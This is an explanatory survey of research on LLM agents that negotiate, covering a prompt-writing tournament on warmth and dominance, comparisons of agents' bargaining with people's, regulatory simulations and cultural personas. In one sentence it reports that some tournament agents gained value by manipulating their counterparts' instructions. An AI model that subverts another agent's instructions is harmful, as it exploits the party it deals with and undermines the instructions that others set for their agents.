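Negotiators usually both want a deal but disagree about its terms, so each has to decide how hard to push. Theorists have long advised people to be firm about their own interests while showing concern for the other side. This advice is hard to test on people because few can keep up both at once. A competition between hundreds of agents tested part of it and found that warm agents earned more than cold ones, almost entirely because they reached more deals.

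### Claiming value and creating it

Suppose someone is selling a used chair that a shop would buy for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one elsewhere for $90. These alternatives are each side's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). A negotiator's BATNA normally sets their reservation price, the worst price they would accept. Any price between $40 and $90 leaves both sides better off than walking away, so this range is the zone of possible agreement. If the buyer could get a similar chair for $35, there would be no such zone, and both should walk away.

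At a price of $60, the seller gains $20 and the buyer $30. At $70, the seller gains $30 and the buyer $20. The total is $50 at any price between the seller's minimum of $40 and the buyer's maximum of $90, so this is distributive bargaining, in which one side can gain only at the other's expense.

In integrative bargaining, the parties negotiate over several issues and can increase the total value of the deal. For example, a recruiter and a job candidate might negotiate salary and start date. A high salary is worth up to 70 points to the candidate, and a late start up to 30. The recruiter needs someone soon, so an early start is worth up to 70 points to them and a low salary up to 30.

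| Agreement | Candidate | Recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle salary, middle start date | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| Highest salary, earliest start | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0 + 70 = 70 | 140 |

If each side gives way on the issue it cares about less, both do 20 points better than if they meet halfway on both issues, even though meeting halfway looks fair. Negotiation researchers call this trade logrolling. To find it, the two sides have to learn each other's priorities, which is risky because a candidate who admits that the start date hardly matters may concede it without getting anything in return. According to the theory, warmth should help, because people share more with someone they trust.

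Negotiators care about more than the terms of a deal. Subjective value is how they feel afterwards about the outcome, the fairness of the process and the relationship. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites evidence that higher subjective value in one negotiation predicts better economic results in the next.

### The competition

In February 2025, a team led by MIT researchers held a tournament modelled on Axelrod's, in which people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another. The first version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, reports 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations. The study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives the published figures as over 180,000 negotiations and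 entrants from more than 40 countries.

The larger total includes a preliminary round, in which 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent, in both roles, in three exercises. One exercise was over the price of a chair, and the other two were over a rental contract and an employment contract, each with several issues to settle.

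Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The harness prompted the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation, then gave it a role, the facts of the exercise and the entrant's prompt. Agents that failed to agree each earned nothing in the price exercises and 500 points in the contract exercises, where the maximum was 3,500. The organisers judged agents on the value they claimed, the total value created, their counterparts' subjective value and the number of messages they needed.

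Vaccaro and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. They defined warmth as being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs, and dominance as being firm or forceful about one's own. A prompt could score high on both. The prompt for one successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", told it to put building rapport above everything else, but also to use what it learned to get as much as it could. One of the researchers checked the scoring by rating a fifth of the prompts by hand, and agreed well with GPT-4.5 (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

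### Why warm agents earned more

The table shows how much more or less an agent earned if its prompt scored 50 points higher on one scale and the same on the other. The figures are scaled up from the estimates in the 2025 paper. An asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Exercise | Share reaching a deal | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
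|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 | −$1* | +$0.50* |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1* | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 69% | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points* | +28 points |
| Rental | 63% | +226 points | −90 points | −17 points* | +10 points* |

Warmer agents earned more in every exercise, by 7% to 16% of the average. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warmer agents earned less, significantly so in three of the four exercises. The evidence on dominance is weaker. Dominant agents got significantly better terms in two exercises but earned more overall only in the chair negotiation.

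Warm agents can earn less per deal but more overall by reaching more deals. In an invented example, two agents each negotiate 100 times and earn nothing when talks fail. The cold agent reaches 60 deals and averages 60 points per deal, for a total of 3,600. The warm agent averages 52 points per deal but reaches 80 deals, for a total of 4,160.

The warm agent's average may be 8 points lower because it conceded more in every deal, or because it also reached deals with difficult counterparts. Suppose 60 of the counterparts are easy to deal with, and both agents get 60 points from each of them. Another 20 walk away from the cold agent but settle with the warm one on terms that give it 28 points. The warm agent's average is then 52, although it did as well as the cold agent with every counterpart that both could reach a deal with. Comparing only completed deals cannot separate these two explanations.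 Every agent in the competition faced the same counterparts, so researchers could separate them by comparing the terms that warm and cold agents got from each counterpart.

The benefit of warmth depends on how often negotiations fail, and 25% to 37% of those in the competition did. If the cold agent in the example reached 95 deals at 60 points each and the warm one reached 99 at 52, the cold agent would win by 5,700 points to 5,148. Warmth could therefore be a handicap with a model that rarely walked away from a profitable deal, if warm agents really do concede more. GPT-4o-mini is well behind current models, and *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading agents now negotiate at the level of MBA students. A large difference in power might have a similar effect. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Curhan as saying that a party with very poor alternatives may keep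 negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly.

Extreme coldness did badly here. MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim any value. Even so, the 157 people who entered both rounds wrote prompts that were, on average, less warm and more dominant after the preliminary results.

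These are averages, and warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation in earnings between individual negotiations. Much of that variation comes from whether a particular pair reached a deal, which no single prompt controls. The two scores explain more of the differences between agents' average earnings, roughly a tenth in the price exercises and a quarter in the contract exercises. The researchers also did not assign warmth at random. People who wrote warm prompts may have included more advice about compromising or keeping the conversation going, and that advice could have produced the extra deals.

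### Did warmth help agents find better trades?

Warm agents also created more total value in the two contract exercises, but the effect disappears when the analysis is limited to completed deals. The result therefore gives little support to the theory that trust helps negotiators discover trades.

In the employment exercise, almost every deal was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined, while a failed negotiation was worth 1,000, or 500 to each side. The average value an agent created therefore depended almost entirely on how often it reached a deal. The least successful agent did so 44% of the time and the most successful 84%, which should give averages of about 2,450 and 3,760 points. The actual lowest and highest averages were 2,457 and 3,772.

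This wide range shows how much agents lose when talks fail, though Vaccaro and colleagues take it as evidence of how important integrative skill is. The competition can't show whether warmth helps agents find hidden trades, because the agents that reached a deal hardly differed in how good their trades were.

Warmer agents also left their counterparts with higher subjective value, mainly because fewer of their negotiations failed. After each negotiation, agents rated their counterpart and the outcome on a standard questionnaire. An agent whose prompt scored 50 points higher for warmth received ratings 0.25 to 0.5 points higher overall, but no more than about 0.02 points higher when there was a deal, because agents rated nearly all completed deals similarly. Some of the link between warmth and subjective value also comes from the scoring instructions, which count advice on raising the counterpart's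 subjective value as a sign of warmth.

The results also gave little support to the idea that warmth and dominance are especially powerful together. When the researchers added a term for the combination, it made almost no difference. There was more support for the textbook advice to prepare. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. Some other agents claimed a lot of value by manipulating their counterparts' instructions, a tactic that theories of human negotiation don't cover.

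Even where the results match the theory, they are not a fully independent test of it. As in the naming game, the agents may have learned their habits from text about people, and telling them to pretend otherwise does not undo that. The researchers also recruited some entrants from negotiation courses, so the prompts probably included parts of the theory.

### Do agents and people give the same ratings?

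The researchers also checked whether agents' ratings of a negotiation resemble people's. The first version of their paper reports a correlation of 0.54, based on people who had negotiated with agents from the competition. The revised version uses a separate study, in which people had negotiated with each other or with an AI. An agent without any entrant's prompt read the transcript, took one person's point of view and filled in the questionnaire that person had answered. The correlation was 0.58, based on 228 ratings.

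A correlation of 0.54 means that the agents' ratings account for about 29% of the variation in people's ratings, so an agent can roughly judge how satisfied somebody was with a conversation. This is easier than it sounds because the transcript includes the person's own messages, and people often show in writing whether they are pleased. If some of the negotiations ended without a deal, rating those lower would also produce some correlation.

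Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the patterns among their agents probably reflect psychological dynamics that would also emerge between people. The correlation cannot show this, because it concerns opinions about a finished negotiation, and people might still offer different prices or walk away at different points than agents do. The raters also differed, since those in the competition were the negotiating agents themselves, following their entrants' prompts. Finding out whether agents bargain as people do requires comparing the two directly.

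### Setting warmth like a dial

Negotiation researchers have some reason to look beyond human volunteers. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft call the effect of personality on negotiation a "long-standing mystery" with decades of null and inconsistent findings. Vaccaro and Curhan review one experiment in which communicating warmly hurt people's results when they bargained over price, and another in which showing positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions. Results from the competition suggest that warmth leads to more deals but worse terms. This would partly reconcile the findings, because a study's conclusion would depend on which of the two it measured.

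Vaccaro and Curhan propose to settle such questions through "personality engineering", in which researchers set an agent's personality precisely and observe how the results change. They would place agents on the interpersonal circumplex, a long-established map of social behaviour whose two axes are warmth and dominance. In the competition, entrants wrote whatever they liked and the researchers scored it afterwards. Under this proposal, the researchers would set the warmth and dominance themselves, so warm and cold agents would not also differ in whatever else their writers included.

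Such an experiment is hard to run with people, because they interpret "be somewhat warm" in different ways, get tired, and turn cold when the other side is hostile. Few can be very warm and very dominant at once, although many theories consider that ideal. Vaccaro and Curhan argue that agents can adopt any combination of warmth and dominance, hold it throughout a negotiation, and start the next one unaffected by the last. Agents can also run enough negotiations to test every pairing. Five levels of warmth and five of dominance give 25 personalities, and therefore 625 pairings of buyer and seller. Running each pairing 100 times takes 62,500 negotiations, about a third of what the competition ran.

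The most basic question for such an experiment is which mix of warmth and dominance works best, and for which outcome. The mix that claims the most value may leave counterparts dissatisfied. The best mix may also depend on the counterpart's personality, on who has more power, and on whether there is one issue or several. Timing is another possibility, since warmth could matter most early on, while the two sides are building trust, and dominance near the end. Vaccaro and Curhan also want to compare the circumplex with other descriptions of personality, and to find out whether people respond to a warm agent as they do to a warm person. (They do not treat agents as replacements for people, and suggest calibrating large simulations against smaller human samples.)

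They acknowledge three limits. An agent's warm behaviour may not correspond to anything like a human disposition. The dial may be uneven, so raising warmth from 60 to 70 could change behaviour by a different amount than raising it from 70 to 80. The same personality may also produce different behaviour on another model, so researchers would have to repeat each experiment across models and prompts.

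They may also be too confident that agents stay in character. In the moral debates described earlier, agents often drifted towards whatever their partners had just written. A study of this kind would need to measure warmth throughout each negotiation, as Vaccaro and Curhan recommend, rather than assume that the prompt keeps it constant.

### Is a warm prompt a warm personality?

Psychologists use "trait" to mean a lasting tendency that shows up in many situations, and most people have a given trait to a moderate degree. A model prompted to have a trait may follow that instruction far more literally than any person acts on a trait.

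Several studies suggest that instructing agents to be agreeable, a trait closely related to warmth, has different effects in different negotiations. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) simulated job negotiations in which highly agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95% of runs and disagreeable ones in none. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable buyers disputing a refund had given up more than 40% of it by the last turns, while disagreeable buyers conceded less than 10% for most of the dialogue. But in the low-stakes negotiations simulated for *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026), agreeableness moderately reduced the points agents earned and did not increase the number of deals.

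*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) used 248 recorded dialogues in which people played a buyer and a seller arguing over a jersey. The researchers ran the same dispute with agents whose personality profiles followed the distribution among the human participants. No personality trait significantly predicted how well people did, but higher agreeableness predicted lower scores for agents on all three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Neuroticism made people less likely to accept an offer, but had no such effect on any of the models. The set-up may have contributed to the agreeableness result, because the researchers made agreeable agents care more about getting an apology, which changed what a deal was worth to them. Still, a researcher who studied only the agents would have concluded that agreeable people do worse in disputes,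 which the human data do not support.

The competition's warmth scores are even further from a trait, since GPT-4.5 assigned them by reading the prompts and not by observing the agents. Still, agents with warmer prompts asked more questions, expressed more thanks and used more positive language. Vaccaro and colleagues' warmth measure is best understood as capturing a style of negotiating that an agent adopts on instruction. The closest human equivalent is an experiment in which people deliberately act warm, whatever their own temperament. The competition therefore provides little evidence on whether naturally warm people make better negotiators.

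## Do agents bargain the way people do?

When people and agents do the same bargaining task, the agents sometimes earn as much as people do but make noticeably different offers. Some agents also bargain in a lively, varied way but almost never reach a deal.

### Trading coloured chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest comparison. In it, 216 people in the United States played a trading game in groups of three, and groups of agents then replayed every game from the same starting position.

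Each of the three players starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Other colours are worth between $0.10 and $1, depending on the player, and players know only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accept or decline, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. People kept the value they gained as real money.

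Qian and colleagues calculated the largest total gain that each group could have achieved without leaving any player worse off. These are the average shares of that maximum that each kind of group reached:

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

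The Bayesian program is an ordinary algorithm written for this game. It starts with a range of values that the other players might have, rules out any that their decisions contradict, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

With three colours, the difference between GPT-4o and people was not statistically significant, though the comparison could easily have missed a gap of several points. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only other model tested, did much worse. Both models date from 2024.

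GPT-4o's proposals differed from people's. In the three-colour game, people's accepted proposals typically gave one chip for each chip requested and earned the proposer $1.10. GPT-4o's typically gave 1.6 chips for each one requested and earned $0.20. The Bayesian program's typically gave 0.9 chips and earned $3.20. Qian and colleagues give no acceptance rates, but they report that other agents readily accepted the language models' offers, while players often rejected the Bayesian program's. People's offers met with fewer rejections than the program's.

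GPT-4o groups created about as much value as human groups, although their proposers gained less from each trade. The agents that accepted must therefore have gained more, or more trades must have gone through. GPT-4o agents often missed better trades because they traded so readily. In one game, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left.

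Qian and colleagues suspect that agents concede so much partly because post-training rewards cooperative conversation. But some of the apparent generosity may be miscalculation. Agents were prompted to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that lost them money, yet Gemini's typical accepted proposal in the two-colour game cost the proposer $0.10.

The researchers interpret people's one-for-one swaps as a sign of fairness. But an equal swap is not necessarily fair when players value the chips differently, and people may also have liked these swaps because they are easy to work out. When asked about their strategy, participants mentioned maximising profit about twice as often as collaborating.

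People in this study bargained only with people, and agents only with copies of the same model, so GPT-4o's offers might have had different results with human partners. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) is better suited to that question because its participants bargain in real time with either another person or a GPT-based agent.

### Better traders than people

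Qian and colleagues also tried two newer but smaller models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 90% of the models' proposals swapped one chip for another. This matched the human ratio, but the trades were so small that the agents created much less value than people did.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) later built agents for the same game on Gemini 2.5 Flash with more elaborate prompts, and these agents outperformed people. The same model can therefore trade better than people or much worse, depending on how it is prompted, so a comparison with people applies to a model and its harness together.

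Zhu and colleagues then gave 243 people access to such an agent in three forms. An "advisor" suggested a move, a "coach" commented on the person's own idea, and a "delegate" traded on the person's behalf. Participants liked the advisor best (44%, compared with 19% for the delegate), but groups gained significantly more only when they had access to the delegate. With the advisor and the coach, people often changed or ignored the agent's suggestions, and their trades became more like those people make without help.

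This suggests that people's trading style does not come only from failing to find better trades, since the advisor showed them some. Zhu and colleagues attribute the changes to caution and social norms, though participants may have distrusted the advice. Either way, an agent meant to stand in for a person would have to reproduce this reluctance, even if it traded less well as a result.

### Haggling over a house

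*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents negotiating the price of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would take no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment by Heddaya and colleagues, and *LLM Rationalis?* does not state how many it used.

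To study the timing of concessions, they fitted a curve to each side's offers:

$$y = d + b\tanh(ax - c),$$

where $x$ is the turn and $y$ the offer. The curve is S-shaped. The value of $b$ sets how far the negotiator moves in total, and $a$ sets how suddenly. From this they calculated a rigidity score. A negotiator who holds firm and then makes most of their concessions in one short burst scores close to 1, and one who concedes steadily scores close to 0. These are the results when the two sides could talk:

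| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People typically agreed on prices in the middle, while agents settled on prices that favoured the buyer. With two of the models, the buyer typically got the entire gain. Restricting the two sides to exchanging numbers barely changed the prices.

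Agent sellers timed their concessions roughly as human sellers did, but agent buyers conceded more steadily than human buyers. The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on price because most negotiations lasted only five or six turns, and a curve with four adjustable values can fit so few offers in many ways.

The findings on opening offers are harder to accept. Shah and colleagues report that agent buyers "anchored" at $225,000, and people near $230,000. They define the anchor as the opening offer in one place and as the centre of the fitted curve in another. The figures make sense only as centres of the curves. People's anchors were $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, so if these were opening offers, buyers would have started by offering more than sellers asked.

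Agent buyers may have stayed so close to $225,000 because their prompt set it as the target price. The buyer's prompt in a follow-up experiment did so, but the main experiment may have used different wording. Shah and colleagues describe the agents' prompts as similar to the instructions people received, so people may have had the same target and treated it more loosely.

The follow-up gave one or both sides a stronger or weaker position, for example by telling the seller that a recession made the sale urgent. This had little effect on the agents' prices. Whether the seller was strong or weak, the median price was $235,000 for GPT-4.1 nano, $232,500 for GPT-4.1 mini and $225,000 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 mini's median dropped to $225,000 when the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of neighbouring houses. No people took part in the follow-up, so it doesn't show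 how far the agents differ from people in their sensitivity to bargaining power.

### Plausible behaviour and the best move

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes models used as solvers, which find the best move, from models used as samplers, which behave as people plausibly might, including by conceding late, misjudging the other side and accepting mediocre deals. A perfect solver might give the same answer in a hundred runs, but a good sampler's answers should vary as much as those of a hundred people. In the chip game, the Bayesian program was the best solver but a poor sampler, because people do not trade the way it does.

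Andric tested models as samplers in simulated talks over new regulations. Five agents took part, one representing a public authority and the others the affected parties. In the first scenario, two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group negotiated limits on banks' trading. The second scenario was the same except that the industry was united. The third concerned emergency cuts to the electricity supply.

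Each negotiation lasted up to 15 turns. On each turn, one agent chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and gave a short reason. The agent had a private list of goals and red lines and could see the last five turns. Every prompt included a warning that the authority would decide any unresolved issues after the final turn.

A fixed rule then classified the ending based on the last ten turns. A compromise required at least 30% of those turns to be concessions, from at least two agents. A consensus required at least 80% to be concessions or support, and every turn in the final round had to be one or the other. Anything else counted as no agreement.

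Andric ran four models (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2) under these conditions:

| Condition | Runs | Ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 180 | 1 |
| Standard prompt with reasoning on (three models) | 135 | 0 |
| Structured notebook, no reasoning | 180 | 141 |

The notebook had five headings: the agent's own concessions, the others' concessions, the state of the talks, an assessment of the other parties, and the open issues. The agent rewrote it before every move, and nobody else saw it.

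Reasoning changed how the agents bargained but didn't help them agree. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn of all 45 runs. By contrast, DeepSeek's 15 runs of the electricity scenario with reasoning all followed different paths, and in 93% of them at least one agent moved from resisting to conceding or offering support. Yet all 15 ended without agreement. Andric read the closing turns and found that agents were still rejecting one another's core demands. In a rerun that gave DeepSeek more room to write, 2 of 45 negotiations ended in agreement.

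The harness could have caused some of this failure, because it recorded every unreadable reply as opposition. But if all those replies had been counted as concessions, at most 5 of the 135 runs with reasoning would have reached agreement. Andric also discarded one batch in which a provider outage had made every reply fail. No run in that batch reached agreement, the same result as in the real negotiations.

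### What the notebook changed

Agents with the notebook could write more, remember more and think privately before acting. Andric tested each of these advantages separately, mostly on Gemini. Agents reached no agreements when given more room to write, free-form private notes, a notebook with more general headings, or a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns remained. They still compromised when Andric removed the vocabulary of concessions from the original notebook. The agents apparently had to record the state of the negotiation themselves, though it is unclear why this worked.

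The notebook also doesn't make agents realistic. With it, Gemini agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs, and Andric considers near-universal compromise as implausible as near-universal failure. The high compromise rate shows only that these models could reach agreement under the rules.

There is another objection. The agents lost nothing if the authority decided, so refusing to concede may have been perfectly sensible. To test this, Andric replaced the models with simple hand-coded agents that followed strategies from research on negotiation. In the most successful strategy, the agent conceded on turn $t$ with probability

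$$(t/15)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ varied between agents from 0.5 to 3. An agent with $\beta = 1$ would concede 20% of the time on turn 3 and 80% of the time on turn 12. With $\beta = 3$, it would concede less than 1% of the time on turn 3 and 51% on turn 12. Once it had softened twice and seen others soften twice, it supported a deal.

| Strategy of the hand-coded agents | Agreements in 15 runs |
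|---|---|
| Concede more often as the deadline approaches | 14 |
| The same, with 10% random moves | 13 |
| A mixture of strategies | 13 |
| Support a deal once others have softened enough | 7 |
| Wait for somebody else to concede first | 0 |
| Never concede | 0 |

GPT-5.2 with reasoning behaved like the agents that never concede. DeepSeek behaved more like the agents that wait for someone else to concede first, since it often softened its position but never reached a deal. Agreement seems to depend on someone conceding first, and without the notebook the models rarely did this consistently enough.

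These controls show that agreement was possible. They are weaker evidence that holding out was unreasonable, since the successful agents conceded only because Andric had programmed them to. People with the same red lines, and a fallback that carried no penalty if talks failed, might also hold out. Andric tested no people and relied on outside figures instead. In most negotiation experiments, talks succeed more often than they fail, and negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. A rate of one agreement in 315 is far below both.

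It is also far below what agents manage elsewhere. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), copies of the same model bargained with each other over supply contracts and reached a deal 98.9% of the time. So agents can reach agreement, and Andric's rules and prompts probably explain much of the failure. Prompts also mattered in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, where warm agents closed more deals.

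### Agents that bargain for different people

Copies of one model with similar prompts may behave too similarly to represent a population. One way to add variety is to have real people write the prompts.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to instruct agents that would negotiate over a used car. The seller could otherwise trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each of them wrote instructions for both a buyer and a seller, could test them as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus if their agents gained more. Other participants bargained over the same car themselves.

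The agents' results varied at least as much as those of human pairs, which would not be expected if the model alone determined the deals. The characteristics of the people who wrote the instructions explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these characteristics. The content of the instructions, converted into numbers, explained about 63%.

These agents therefore resembled people in how much their results varied. But gender and personality sometimes predicted opposite results for agents and for people bargaining directly. Kwon and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they assigned personalities to agents in a dispute. Some of the variation in *Agentic Interactions* also reflected "machine fluency", or skill at getting an agent to pursue one's goals, which plays no part when people bargain for themselves. A simulation could therefore produce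 the right spread of prices but be wrong about who gets the good ones.

Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. But in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded employees' real belongings, more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones.

### Which results have to match?

In the chip game, GPT-4o gained as much as people on average but made proposals unlike theirs. DeepSeek with reasoning produced 15 different transcripts that all ended the same way. A match with people in average outcomes, variety of transcripts or how often talks succeed is therefore weak evidence of a match in the other two, so researchers need to test each one separately. *PieArena* found that leading agents now perform at the level of MBA students in negotiations, but this result doesn't show whether they negotiate in the same way.

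Checking how often negotiations end in agreement can take very few runs when the failure is extreme. If all 15 runs end without agreement, the true failure rate is probably at least 80%, using a standard 95% confidence bound. Andric recommends rejecting a model for this kind of simulation if nearly all its negotiations fail or nearly all succeed. Agents that pass this check could still be unrealistic, because they could reach agreement at a plausible rate while making implausible offers. To test this, researchers would need to have people negotiate under the same rules, then compare their offers and deal terms with the agents', as well as their agreement rates.

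### Judging agents against theory

Liang and Xu are more interested in whether agents serve the companies that use them than in whether they resemble people. They compare the agents' behavior with an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

In one bargaining game, a buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. Both sides learn from the prompt how much value they lose with each round of delay. In equilibrium, they agree after 1.25 rounds on average, because each side makes or accepts an offer that accounts for what the other could gain by waiting.

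Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 where each model bargained with itself under the standard rules, agents captured 95.4% of the possible gain before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and once delay is counted, they captured 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

The strongest models from each company (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) captured 98.9% of the possible gain before accounting for delay, compared with 91.0% for the older models. They also took longer to settle, at 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75, because they made and rejected more proposals. The older models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

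How buyers and sellers split the gain depended on the model's developer. Buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, although the prompts were the same. A researcher who used only one company's models could easily mistake their bias for a general fact about buyers and sellers. The split depended even more on how patient the prompt told each side to be.

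Agents that do well by this standard may not bargain the way people do. In the chip game, people achieved 59% of the possible gain and the Bayesian program achieved 80%, so agents that moved from the human figure towards the program's would have become better traders but worse stand-ins for people. Human behaviour may sometimes be close to the standard, since experiments that Liang and Xu cite found that people also agree often and without much delay when one side has private information.

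GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max are newer than any of the models that Qian and colleagues or Shah and colleagues compared with people. Neither Liang and Xu nor Andric had people play their games, so it is unclear whether these newer models bargain more like people or are just better at bargaining.

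## Can agents reproduce differences between cultures?

People from different societies often play the same economic game differently. Agents also change their behaviour when researchers give them a different nationality, way of life or language, but the changes seldom match the differences between people from those groups.

### How people differ

Economists long ran nearly all their bargaining experiments on university students. The results looked much the same everywhere, which could mean that all people bargain alike or only that students do. To find out which, twelve field researchers took the experiments to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, as Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). A longer account, *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), covers ultimatum, dictator and public goods games.

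*In Search of Homo Economicus* reports that people did not behave as purely self-interested players in any of the societies studied. Behaviour varied much more between groups than earlier research had found, and a substantial part of this variation was related to economic life. People cooperated more in societies that were more involved in markets, and in those where cooperation brought greater benefits.

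People may offer a stranger little for reasons other than selfishness, such as keeping the money for their family. One of the experimenters points out on Evonomics that the games involve cash and brief encounters, while life in these societies depends on kinship, reciprocity and status.

### Three ways to give an agent a culture

The simplest method is to put a country in the persona, sometimes with scores from surveys. The World Values Survey has asked people in over 120 societies about their values. Another common source is the work of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six dimensions:

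- power distance (how far people accept unequal power)
- individualism
- masculinity (roughly, valuing competition over care)
- uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguity)
- long-term orientation
- indulgence (how freely people pursue enjoyment)

These scores describe countries. A persona that gives one software engineer a power distance of 90 turns a national average into a personality trait.

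Researchers can instead write a profile from texts about a society. This gives the agent far more detail, but the agent depends on what outsiders chose to write. The third method is to change the language of the conversation, in the hope that the model learned habits of behaviour along with the language. If the researchers also translate the instructions, any change in behaviour could come from the wording of the translation.

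### Agents built from web pages

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) used profiles to build "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Orma of Kenya, the Aché of Paraguay, and the Machiguenga, Tsimané and Yanomami of the Amazon. For each society, a program ran a Google search for what characterises the group, collected the text of the top results and selected the most relevant passages. GPT-4 turned these passages into a profile. The researchers gave the profile to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and told it to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

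Each agent had $10, described as a day's pay, and answered yes or no to 11 possible splits, from giving nothing to giving everything. The agents did not play against each other. The researchers asked every question 100 times per society. They conclude that the agents' behavior qualitatively resembles that of real people, but their tables give this only limited support.

As dictators, the six agents together approved 178 of 6,600 splits, or less than 3%. Human dictators cannot reject nearly every split, because they have to divide the money somehow. The Yanomami agent approved only four of 1,100 splits, which González Bonorino and colleagues describe as close to pure self-interest. But a selfish dictator would keep all the money, and the Yanomami agent refused to do so 99 times out of 100.

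The few approvals do not follow the human pattern either. The Tsimané agent agreed to give nothing 21 times, more than any other agent, while the Hadza agent did so 7 times. In the field studies the researchers summarise, Tsimané dictators gave 41% on average and most often gave half. Hadza dictators gave 20% to 30% on average and most often gave between nothing and 10%.

The ultimatum game allows a fuller comparison. In this table, "low offers" are offers of 10% to 30%, and the figures for people come from the same summary of field studies.

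| Society | People's most common offer | Offer the agent approved most often | Offers people rejected | Low offers the agent rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 30% | 60% | 24% | 77% |
| Machiguenga | 15% | 60% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Tsimané | 25% | 60% and 70% (tied) | 0% | 68% |
| Orma | 30% | 60% | 4% | 72% |
| Aché | 50% | 60% | 0% | 73% |
| Yanomami | no data | 50% and 60% (tied) | no data | 91% |

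In field studies, Machiguenga people made the lowest offers, but the agent representing them approved a 60% offer 75 times out of 100, more often than any other agent.

As responders, the agents match the field data in one respect. The Hadza rejected more offers than the other four groups with field data, and the Hadza agent rejected more low offers than those groups' agents. If the agents' ranking were random, the Hadza agent would still come first one time in five. González Bonorino and colleagues report that the Hadza agent rejected significantly more low offers than both the Machiguenga and the Tsimané agents, but in their table only the difference from the Machiguenga agent is significant. They also suggest that the agents reject so much because recent web pages reflect these societies' growing involvement in markets. This doesn't explain why every agent sometimes turned down the entire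 $10, as the Yanomami agent did 62 times out of 100.

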